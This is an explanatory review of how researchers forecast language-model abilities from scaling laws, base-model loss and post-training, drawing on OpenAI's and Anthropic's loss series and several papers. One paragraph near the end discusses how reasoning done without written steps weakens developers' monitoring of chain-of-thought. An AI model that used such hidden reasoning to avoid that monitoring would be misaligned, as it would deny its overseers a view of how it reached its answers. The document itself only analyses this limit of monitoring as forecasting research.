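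The model also predicts how loss depends on size and data. If every skill uses the same number of parameters, *n* grows in proportion to *N*, so the exponent for parameters is *a*. If a network needs a certain number of examples to learn each skill, it learns fewer than ten times as many skills from ten times the data, because the remaining skills are rarer. The exponent for data is then *a*/(1 + *a*), or 0.23 in the example.

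Xu and colleagues found that when data is scarce, extra unique text helps large models more than small ones. The quantization model may explain why: in their derivation from it, parameters and unique data jointly limit how many skills a model can learn, so a shortage of one reduces the benefit of the other.

### Evidence for and against separate skills

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. For each subtask, a small network had to work out whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law. The network learned each subtask abruptly, mostly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly as a power law. The mechanism can therefore work, but the researchers had built separate skills into the problem.

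The evidence from language models is more mixed. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models on about 10 million individual tokens. On some tokens, the loss dropped at one model size, as the theory predicts when a token depends on a single skill. On most, it fell at several sizes. This fits the theory if those tokens depend on several skills, but it also fits a theory in which learning is gradual. The researchers had only one run at each size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

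They also tried to find the skills directly. Using the smallest Pythia model, they grouped 10,000 tokens by which parameters mattered for predicting them, and many groups had a clear theme, such as continuing a numbered sequence. Given how the models' loss scaled with size, the theory predicts that group sizes fall off with an exponent of −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. That agrees with the prediction, but the test is weak because an uncertainty of 0.2 allows *a* to be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.44. Learning ten times as many skills would remove 9% of the reducible loss at the low end of that range and 64% at the high end.

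*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) points out that the theory also usually underestimates the exponent for training length, which describes how fast loss falls during training. It does the same for the corrected Chinchilla law, where the parameter exponent is 0.348 and the theory therefore predicts a data exponent of 0.348/1.348 = 0.26, but the fitted value is 0.37.

Part of the reason may be that skills aren't independent. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) argue that the time to learn a skill is proportional to its difficulty divided by its frequency, and that the difficulty depends on what the network already knows. For example, a network that can square a number should learn the eighth power more easily. They trained networks on 64 artificial tasks and again found abrupt learning on each task and a much smoother average.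 When a task had two parts, the loss dropped to a plateau after the network learned one part and dropped again after it learned the other.

Michaud and colleagues suggest that a developer could forecast an ability by estimating how often the ability would help predict the training text. If difficulty matters as well, the developer also has to know which other skills the ability depends on and when the model will have learned them.

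### Chance in what a model learns

Even a complete list of skills and their frequencies might not determine what a particular model will learn, because models that differ only in their random seed can split into a group that has an ability and a group that lacks it. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* found this split on an addition task, even when it scored models on a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer, instead of on whether the answer was exactly right.

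They found a similar split in three settings:

- **Addition.** With one layer, no network could add numbers longer than those it had trained on. Successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers. The share of successes then rose gradually with size, and most runs succeeded only at larger sizes.
- **Grammar.** The researchers trained small transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions. With six layers, most runs applied the correct rule every time, while some always used a simpler rule that gave wrong answers.
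- **Exam questions.** They took Qwen2.5, a family of published language models, and gave the last attention layer and the output layer new random values. They then trained 80 versions on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When 10% of the mixture was MMLU, the versions with 0.5 billion parameters split into a group scoring near 0% and a group at or above the 25% expected from guessing. All the versions with 1.5 billion parameters were around or above 25%.

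The Qwen experiment is the closest to a real language model, but its two groups differed mainly in whether they could answer in the required format. The versions also shared almost all their starting parameters, so the result may not carry over to separate pretraining runs. The overall training loss formed a single smooth cluster across the same kind of runs. Loss forecasts can therefore be accurate even when whether a model gains a particular ability depends on chance.

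Baherwani and colleagues studied full pretraining runs of Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds at each size. They looked for the point in training when a model first gave the correct next token in a short test. In one test, the model had to repeat a string it had just seen. All ten models at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million learned to do this, while some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied widely between seeds.

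To find the cause, the researchers compared the last saved copy of a model without the ability with the first copy that had it. They ran the earlier copy but replaced the attention weights of individual heads with those from the later copy, a technique called patching. Patching the 16 most important heads recovered most of the gain in the probability of the correct answer. The rest of the earlier copy could therefore already perform most of the required computation, but these heads did not yet attend to the right tokens.

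The experiment made the ability appear only one saved copy earlier, which for most of the run meant 1,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens. It also can't serve as a forecast, because the patched attention weights come from a model that already has the ability.

Artificial tasks helped show why the timing varies. To solve them, networks had to learn to attend to only a few of the available tokens, which became harder as the context grew. In one task, networks made no progress in 10,000 steps when each state of the sequence was 512 tokens long. When the researchers nudged the attention towards the right tokens, learning began almost immediately. More attention heads also helped, perhaps because each head is another chance to find the right pattern. This would explain why larger models learn earlier and more reliably.

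All the Pythia models were small, and the tests were basic. The researchers also found that a model could learn different examples of the same task at different times. A model's score on a benchmark with many questions may therefore rise gradually even if the model learns each kind of question suddenly.

### Forecasting a probability

If runs split into successes and failures, a single predicted score can be misleading. Suppose a planned model has a 60% chance of gaining an ability, and would score 85% with it and 5% without it. The expected score is 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 5 = 53%, which is far from either possible score. A more useful forecast gives the 60% chance and the two scores separately. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* likewise recommends predicting both the likelihood of success and the performance of a successful run.

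To estimate the chance of success, a developer can train several seeds at each small size and extrapolate the share that succeed. This takes many runs. Even if all ten runs at some size succeed, as in the string-copying test, the true success rate could plausibly be as low as 74%, since ten successes in a row would still happen about 5% of the time at that rate. Training one large model gives only one success or failure, which isn't enough to check whether a forecast of, for example, 60% was right. But a developer who forecasts many abilities can check whether about 60% of those given a 60% chance appear.

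### Fine-tuning smaller models to bring the threshold forward

Most methods for forecasting task scores need either small models that already beat chance or, like Ruan and colleagues' method, benchmark results from the finished model. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) try to predict when an ability will appear using only models that lack it. Their method relies on the observation that a model fine-tuned on examples of a task beats chance at a higher pretraining loss, and so earlier in pretraining, than it otherwise would. More examples make this happen even earlier.

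The method has four steps:

1. Take saved copies of a small model from different points in its pretraining.
2. Fine-tune each copy on different amounts of task data and measure its score.
3. Fit the scores with *B* + *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0), where *L* is the pretraining loss. The score stays at *B* until the loss falls below the threshold *E*, then rises in a straight line.
4. Let the threshold depend on the number of fine-tuning examples *n* as *E* = *k*(log *n*)ᵃ + *C*, and extrapolate to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

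Snell and colleagues fitted the curves to copies of OpenLLaMA, an open model, with 3 billion parameters and used the versions with 7 and 13 billion to find the true thresholds. The predictions were well within 0.1 nats on all four tasks. They then left out the later copies of the small model to see how early the method would still work, and counted an error of up to 0.1 nats as a success:

| Task | Compute of the first model with the ability, relative to the best model in the fit |
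|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 3.9 |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 |

The limit of 0.1 nats is loose. For MMLU, the first model with the ability used about 5 × 10²² FLOP. The corrected Chinchilla law predicts that 4.3 times as much compute lowers the loss by only about 0.07 nats at that scale. A forecaster might therefore have passed the same test by guessing that the threshold was the loss of the best available model. This comparison is rough because OpenLLaMA had a different training recipe.

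The method gives a range of probable thresholds. This range reflects uncertainty in the fit but not variation between seeds, because all the small copies for a task came from one pretraining run. The method predicts when scores will start to rise, but not how high they will go.

In a harder test, Snell and colleagues used Llama 2 models to forecast results on APPS, a set of programming problems. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of them. The researchers estimated the threshold at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but could not check this because the series had no larger model.

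The researchers don't know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It may speed up the formation of a new mechanism or bring out one that is already there. They warn that the method may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills, and for models with a different architecture or training method. It also predicts much less far ahead than OpenAI's HumanEval forecast, which covered a factor of 1,000 in compute, although OpenAI had smaller models that could already solve some of the problems.

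Other methods also make the task easier for small models. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) uses hints instead of fine-tuning. The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes using simpler proxy tasks whose scores correlate with the later ability. The researchers who proposed these proxy tasks in 2024 found emergent abilities harder to predict than others, but not entirely unpredictable.

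### Measuring very low success rates

A small model that scores zero on a test may still succeed at a rate too low for an ordinary test to detect. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced PassUntil, which keeps sampling answers to a problem until one or two are correct. The researchers stopped after about 100,000 attempts if the model still had not succeeded. The estimated success rate is the number of correct answers divided by the number of attempts.

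They then fitted the success rate *P* as a function of the number of parameters:

*P* = exp(−*cN*⁻ᵃ).

This has the same shape as the curves that OpenAI and Krajewski et al. fitted to compute. The researchers trained two series of models on different data, fitted curves to the models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and predicted the success rate of a model with 2.4 billion parameters. They tried one curve for the whole test and a separate curve for each problem. For problems with too few successes, the per-problem version also used the loss on the correct answer.

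| Test | Measured success rate | Error with one curve | Error with separate curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.99% | +9% | −0.05% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | +21% | +3% |
| Date Understanding | 0.35% | +9% | +2% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.26% | −9% | +19% |

The errors are relative to the measured rate. The 0.05% error was probably partly luck, since the same method was off by 19% on another test and each problem's success rate was estimated from only one or two correct answers. All the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the target model used only about 2.6 times the compute of the largest model in the fit. Still, the results show that small models can make measurable progress on a test where their ordinary score is zero.

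PassUntil works only on tasks where random guessing almost never succeeds, so it doesn't work for multiple-choice questions. The evaluator also needs an automatic way to check answers and enough compute to generate up to 100,000 answers per problem.

The formula failed on eight tasks with unusual patterns that the model had to pick up from examples in the prompt. On five, performance improved increasingly faster than the formula predicted. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded, even with 100,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues fitted curves to these results afterwards but did not predict them.

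They suggest that a model may contain several circuits that can solve the same problem, and that a circuit that is useless in small models can take over in larger ones. An imaginary case shows what this would do to a forecast. Suppose that −log *P* halves with each step up in size for circuit A and falls to a fifth for circuit B, and that the model always uses the better circuit:

| Model size | Circuit A | Circuit B | Forecast from the first two sizes | Actual success rate |
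|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 0.0000002% | – | 1.8% |
| 2 | 13.5% | 1.8% | – | 13.5% |
| 3 | 36.8% | 44.9% | 36.8% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 60.7% | 85.2% | 60.7% | 85.2% |

The first two models follow the formula exactly, so it is impossible to tell from their success rates that the forecast will be too low. More sampling wouldn't help, because it measures the success rate of the whole model, not of each circuit. Hu and colleagues showed that two circuits would fit their curves, but they did not look inside the models for such circuits.

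## From base-model loss to the finished model

Most of the forecasts so far concern base models, but people use finished models. A developer who can accurately forecast a base model's loss still needs to know how far that loss determines what the finished model can do. OpenAI and Anthropic both published data on this question in late 2026.

### OpenAI's loss series

OpenAI's series covers 13 models, tested on the company's private code. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, lists the abilities that Pachocki associates with different levels of loss:

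| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Associated abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 | Usable chain-of-thought reasoning, the starting point for reasoning models |
| Current models | Below 0.80 | Below 2.2 | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | About 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
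| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further transformative abilities, not specified |

A loss of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct token a probability of about 37% (the geometric mean over all tokens). At a loss of 0.76, this probability is about 47%. OpenAI also has an unreleased model with a loss of 0.732, according to *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報.

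Pachocki argues that benchmarks soon become too easy, while the loss has remained the same measure for years and has reliably indicated new abilities. He writes that soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematical problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027. He therefore wants developers to agree on limits, based on the loss and other measurements, and to cross each one only after reaching a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

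### A faster fall since February 2026

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two connected straight lines to the series, leaving out the unreleased model. Cotra and Denain report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.80 would take five years at the first rate and about eight and a half months at the second.

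The slower rate is an average over an uneven period. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but by about 0.01 between GPT-4 and o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. GPT-4.5, a larger model, had a lower loss than both. Mowshowitz dates the renewed improvement to GPT-5.3 and notes that GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5. The change in 2026 therefore followed a period in which the loss barely fell in most of the released models.

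The series does not test a scaling law, because its horizontal axis shows dates. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute instead. Without the compute figures, at least three explanations fit the faster fall:

- **More compute.** OpenAI may have moved further along the same curve by spending more on each run. In that case, the old scaling law could have predicted the new losses.
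- **A better recipe.** Changes to the architecture, optimiser or data may have shifted the curve, so that the same compute now gives a lower loss. OpenAI would then have needed new small runs to make a good forecast.
- **More code in the training text.** Raschka mentions the share of code as something developers still adjust. A larger share would lower the loss on OpenAI's code more than the loss on other text.

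Several of these changes could have happened at once. Testing a scaling law would require OpenAI to publish each model's compute and the loss it had predicted before training the model.

Another obstacle is that nobody knows the irreducible loss of this code, as Pachocki acknowledges. Suppose OpenAI had kept one recipe throughout and the reducible loss fell as a power of compute, with the exponent of 0.178 from the corrected Chinchilla law. Reducing the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would then take about 13 times the compute if the irreducible loss is 0.50, and about 125 times if it is 0.65. The exponent comes from different text and a different recipe, so neither figure is an estimate of the compute OpenAI used.

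Extending the recent line would also be risky. At the recent rate of 0.156 a year, the loss would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months, while at the earlier rate it would take almost a year and a half. The future rate depends on how much compute OpenAI uses and which changes to the recipe succeed, not on the date.

### How far to trust the measurements

Private code is useful as a test set because a model is unlikely to have memorised it. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on that model, quotes OpenAI staff who call the company's codebase their best held-out data because they know it is not available elsewhere. They joke that a model "is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single repository for all of a company's code).

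But a private test set also makes the results hard for outsiders to check. They don't know, for example, whether the series corrects for OpenAI's change of tokenizer after GPT-4. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code as well as GPT-4 would have a per-token loss of 0.91/0.95, or 0.958, compared with GPT-4's 0.91. GPT-4o's reported loss of about 0.904 would then be an improvement of 0.054, although it looks like an improvement of only 0.006.

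An uncorrected change like this would make the years after GPT-4 look too flat and the later acceleration look too sharp by comparison. It could not produce the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

The test set is also small, as OpenAI admits. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies risks from AI, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out. A small sample distorts the absolute figures more than it distorts comparisons between models, because every model predicts the same text. A bigger concern is that the code may cover a narrow range of subjects and styles, so a model could improve on it without improving as much on code in general.

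The choice of code as the held-out text matters even if the loss figures are exact. Lourie, Hu and Cho found that switching the held-out text from web pages to code could reverse which training data seemed better for a task. A model trained on more code may predict OpenAI's software much better without being any better at answering a medical question. Raschka nevertheless finds that the loss series matches his impression of the models' real-world performance surprisingly well.

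### Models with equal losses and different abilities

Anthropic replied in December with its own loss curve. The reply came from Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, who had led the 2020 study of scaling laws for language models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls the loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to solve scientific problems, write code and act as an assistant.

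Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Anthropic's curve runs from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models. Each company measures loss on its own data, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable.

Kaplan compared the losses with AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results into one number. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these figures from the comparison:

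| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 answer without a long chain of written reasoning. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its score is 10 points higher. At that rate, the 0.002 difference in loss between GPT-4o and o3 would correspond to less than 1 point, but o3 scores 22 points higher. It also scores 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-4.5 has the lower loss. Ranking these four models by loss would have put GPT-4.5 first, but its score was third.

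Base-model loss hardly varies among GPT-4o, o1 and o3, so it cannot explain the differences in their scores. The base model may still matter, because a lower loss could have improved all three. The rate of 10 points for 0.028 comes from just two models, whose post-training differed.

Part of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 comes from letting the model write more before it answers, which takes more compute per question. But writing more does not fully explain the progress between reasoning models, since OpenAI (2025) reports that o3 outperformed o1 in ChatGPT at the same response time and cost.

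oaoage describes two other weaknesses that Kaplan sees in a limit based on loss. The first is that a developer can change the number through the way it organises training or formats the test. For example, a company could move some of its training text from pretraining to a later stage. The base model's loss might then be higher even though the finished model is just as capable. A loss limit could also push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Both weaknesses matter for forecasting too. If companies change how they divide training between the stages, the past relation between loss and finished performance will stop holding.

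### How much progress the loss leaves out

Ivanov's estimate covers more models than Kaplan's comparison. With the base model's perplexity held fixed, newer finished models still improved at 52% of the pace of the best public models.

Even a perfect prediction of the loss would therefore have missed about half of the progress. The confidence interval is wide enough that the missing share could be a third or three-quarters. Post-training is the obvious cause, but differences in pretraining data could also contribute.

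Post-training probably accounted for more than 52% of the improvement in OpenAI's models up to late 2025, since their base loss barely changed while their scores rose. This is consistent with Ivanov's figure, which is an average over public models whose base losses were also improving. The importance of post-training also varies between companies and periods.

The timing of past accelerations supports the same conclusion. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread by the blogger that began in 2024, looks at the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which AECI is based. The best models' scores began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. This acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores did not begin to rise about twice as fast until late 2025.

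OpenAI's acceleration in ability thus came more than a year before the acceleration in its loss. Anyone who had tracked only the loss in 2024 would have seen almost no progress. nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning also caused Anthropic's later acceleration. The data for Anthropic are sparse and noisy, and matching dates are weak evidence of a cause.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* explains why it is hard to isolate the contribution of reinforcement learning. Developers began using more of it within the same few months that they gave models more compute for each answer and taught them to write out their reasoning. Epoch found an acceleration around that time, but not on every measure. An index based on WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks, continued along a single straight line. WeirdML V2 gives a model only five attempts to submit working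 code and no external tools, conditions that Epoch suggests recent reinforcement learning has not focused on.

Post-training can also change how developers divide their compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* argues that OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with less training compute by putting more of it into post-training. Doing the same amount of post-training on the larger GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments and more high-quality data, and competition left OpenAI little time to do this. A scaling law for the base model would have predicted that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o, but it could not have predicted that OpenAI would then use less training compute for GPT-5.

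A model's performance also depends on the software around it. Raschka writes that a model gets its knowledge from pretraining, that post-training makes the knowledge accessible, and that the surrounding software lets the model apply it. OpenAI reports that a longer context of 256,000 tokens raised o4-mini's success rate on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, by about 3%, but changed o3's by less than 1%. The base models' losses were the same at both context lengths.

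### Reasoning with and without written steps

Chain-of-thought reasoning greatly improves a model's abilities but does not lower its loss, as Pachocki acknowledges. When researchers measure the loss, the model has to predict each token without first writing down intermediate steps.

Suppose the text contains "47 × 36 =" followed by the answer as a single token. If the base model gives the right answer a probability of 20%, its loss on that token is 1.61 nats. The same model might get the answer right 95% of the time after writing out the multiplication, but its loss on the token would still be 1.61.

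The loss should therefore better predict what a model can work out without writing down its reasoning. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found this pattern in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), where the ability to solve problems without written reasoning closely followed improvements in pretraining.

This finding fits both Ivanov's estimate and Kaplan's comparison. Post-training can greatly improve how a model uses written steps without changing its loss. When a model has to answer immediately, it depends more on what it learned in pretraining. A loss forecast is therefore a better guide to immediate answers than to performance on a task the model can work on for an hour.

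The distinction also matters for safety. Developers monitor reasoning models partly by reading the reasoning that the models write before answering. If a larger base model can solve harder problems without writing out its reasoning, developers learn less from reading it. A forecast of the loss could give them some warning, but they would still need tests to learn which problems the new model can solve without written reasoning.

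### A scaling law for reinforcement learning

If post-training follows a predictable curve, a developer could combine that curve with a forecast of the base model's loss. In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the model makes several attempts at each problem and a program scores the results. The optimiser then makes the tokens in successful attempts more probable. Researchers can track progress by measuring the share of held-out problems the model solves.

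OpenAI reported in 2025 that performance kept improving when, while developing o3, it increased both the compute for reinforcement learning and the amount of reasoning at the time of use by another factor of ten. The company compared this trend with earlier GPT models' improvement from more pretraining compute. It did not publish a formula or a forecast, so the result shows that extra compute helped but not that anyone could predict by how much.

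Khatri, Madaan and colleagues proposed a formula in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, published in 2025. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour of work by one processor. They fitted the success rate *R* with an S-shaped curve:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*M*/*C*)ᵇ).

*C* is the compute used for reinforcement learning so far, and *R*₀ is the success rate before it begins. *A* is the ceiling that the success rate approaches. *M* is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and *b* sets how steep the curve is.

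A power law would be a poor choice over a wide range, because it would eventually predict success rates above 100%. The S-curve stays between *R*₀ and *A*. It also shows whether one recipe is better than another because it makes progress faster (a lower *M* or a higher *b*) or because it raises the level the model can eventually reach (a higher *A*).

The researchers used the formula to compare recipes. Many of the choices they tested mainly affected how quickly the model learned, but others changed the ceiling. For example, using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A developer who compared recipes only in short runs could pick one that learns quickly but has a lower ceiling.

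To test extrapolation, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it over the rest. The later results stayed close to the prediction. They did the same for a larger model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, fitting the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extending it to 45,000.

These extrapolations cover factors of two and about three in compute, while the best loss forecasts cover factors of 100 or more. The ceiling is hard to estimate from the early part of a run, as two hypothetical curves show. Both start at a success rate of 20%. The first has a ceiling of 60%, with *M* = 10 and *b* = 1, and the second has a ceiling of 80%, with *M* = 18 and *b* = 0.94.

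| Compute | Success rate with a ceiling of 60% | Success rate with a ceiling of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.6% | 23.7% |
| 3 | 29.2% | 29.4% |
| 10 | 40.0% | 41.9% |
| 100 | 56.4% | 70.0% |
| 1,000 | 59.6% | 78.7% |

Up to 3 units of compute, the curves differ by at most 0.2 points, which is too little to detect on a test of ordinary length. At 100 units, they differ by almost 14 points. To estimate the ceiling, a forecaster needs results from at least the middle of the curve, where progress starts to slow. The irreducible loss causes the same problem in pretraining, but developers can often ignore it there when the extrapolation is moderate.

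Later work also found steady gains from longer training. Microsoft AI reports that it designed the reinforcement learning for MAI-Thinking-1 to sustain "log-linear" improvement over many thousands of steps, meaning that each doubling of the training length adds about the same number of points. An S-curve can also show this pattern, because its middle is almost straight when compute is on a logarithmic axis. In the first imaginary curve, going from 3.2 to 32 units of compute adds about 21 points, but the next tenfold increase adds only about 8. It is therefore hard to predict where the improvement will end from a run that still follows a straight line.

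Khatri and colleagues' formula also can't forecast a finished model before anyone trains the base model. It extrapolates from a reinforcement-learning run that has already begun, and the starting rate and the ceiling both depend on the base model. In their experiments, the larger model reached a higher ceiling. A developer could run reinforcement learning on several small base models, fit an S-curve to each and extrapolate how the ceiling changes with size. That extrapolation would need its own fitted curve, with only one point per base model, and its errors would add to those of the loss forecast.

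The curve also applies to a particular set of problems. The researchers took their test and training problems from the same source. Epoch's result for WeirdML suggests that progress on some tasks may not carry over to tests with different conditions. The mathematics curve could therefore continue exactly as predicted and still be a poor forecast of how well the model works as a programming assistant.

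### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, said in response to OpenAI's chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Mowshowitz quotes the remark in his discussion of the series.

The objection applies to the abilities in Pachocki's list. He matched them to losses after OpenAI had trained and used the models. He expects important new abilities in the next range, 0.68 to 0.70, but says he does not know which ones, and that perhaps nobody is testing for them today. So even if OpenAI correctly predicted that its next model would have a loss of 0.69, the company would not know what the model would be able to do.

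Some narrower predictions have succeeded. OpenAI and Meta, for example, correctly predicted how GPT-4 and Llama 3 would perform, but each did so for a chosen test that weaker models could already partly solve. It would have been much harder to predict that a model would start to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, because earlier models had few or no successes to extrapolate from.

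Post-training strengthens the objection. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, yet they are 22 points apart on Anthropic's index. The mathematical results that Pachocki associates with a loss of 0.76 may also depend on the model's post-training and on how long OpenAI let it work on each problem. That loss could be necessary but not sufficient, or a model with a higher loss might have achieved the same results with better post-training. OpenAI's series can't distinguish these possibilities, because each released model combines one base model with one form of post-training.

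A developer could separate the effects of base-model loss and post-training by applying the same post-training to several base models with different losses, and then applying different post-training to one of them. To answer Yudkowsky, OpenAI would also have to name specific abilities that it expects to appear at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, choose tests for them and register its predictions before training a model in that range.
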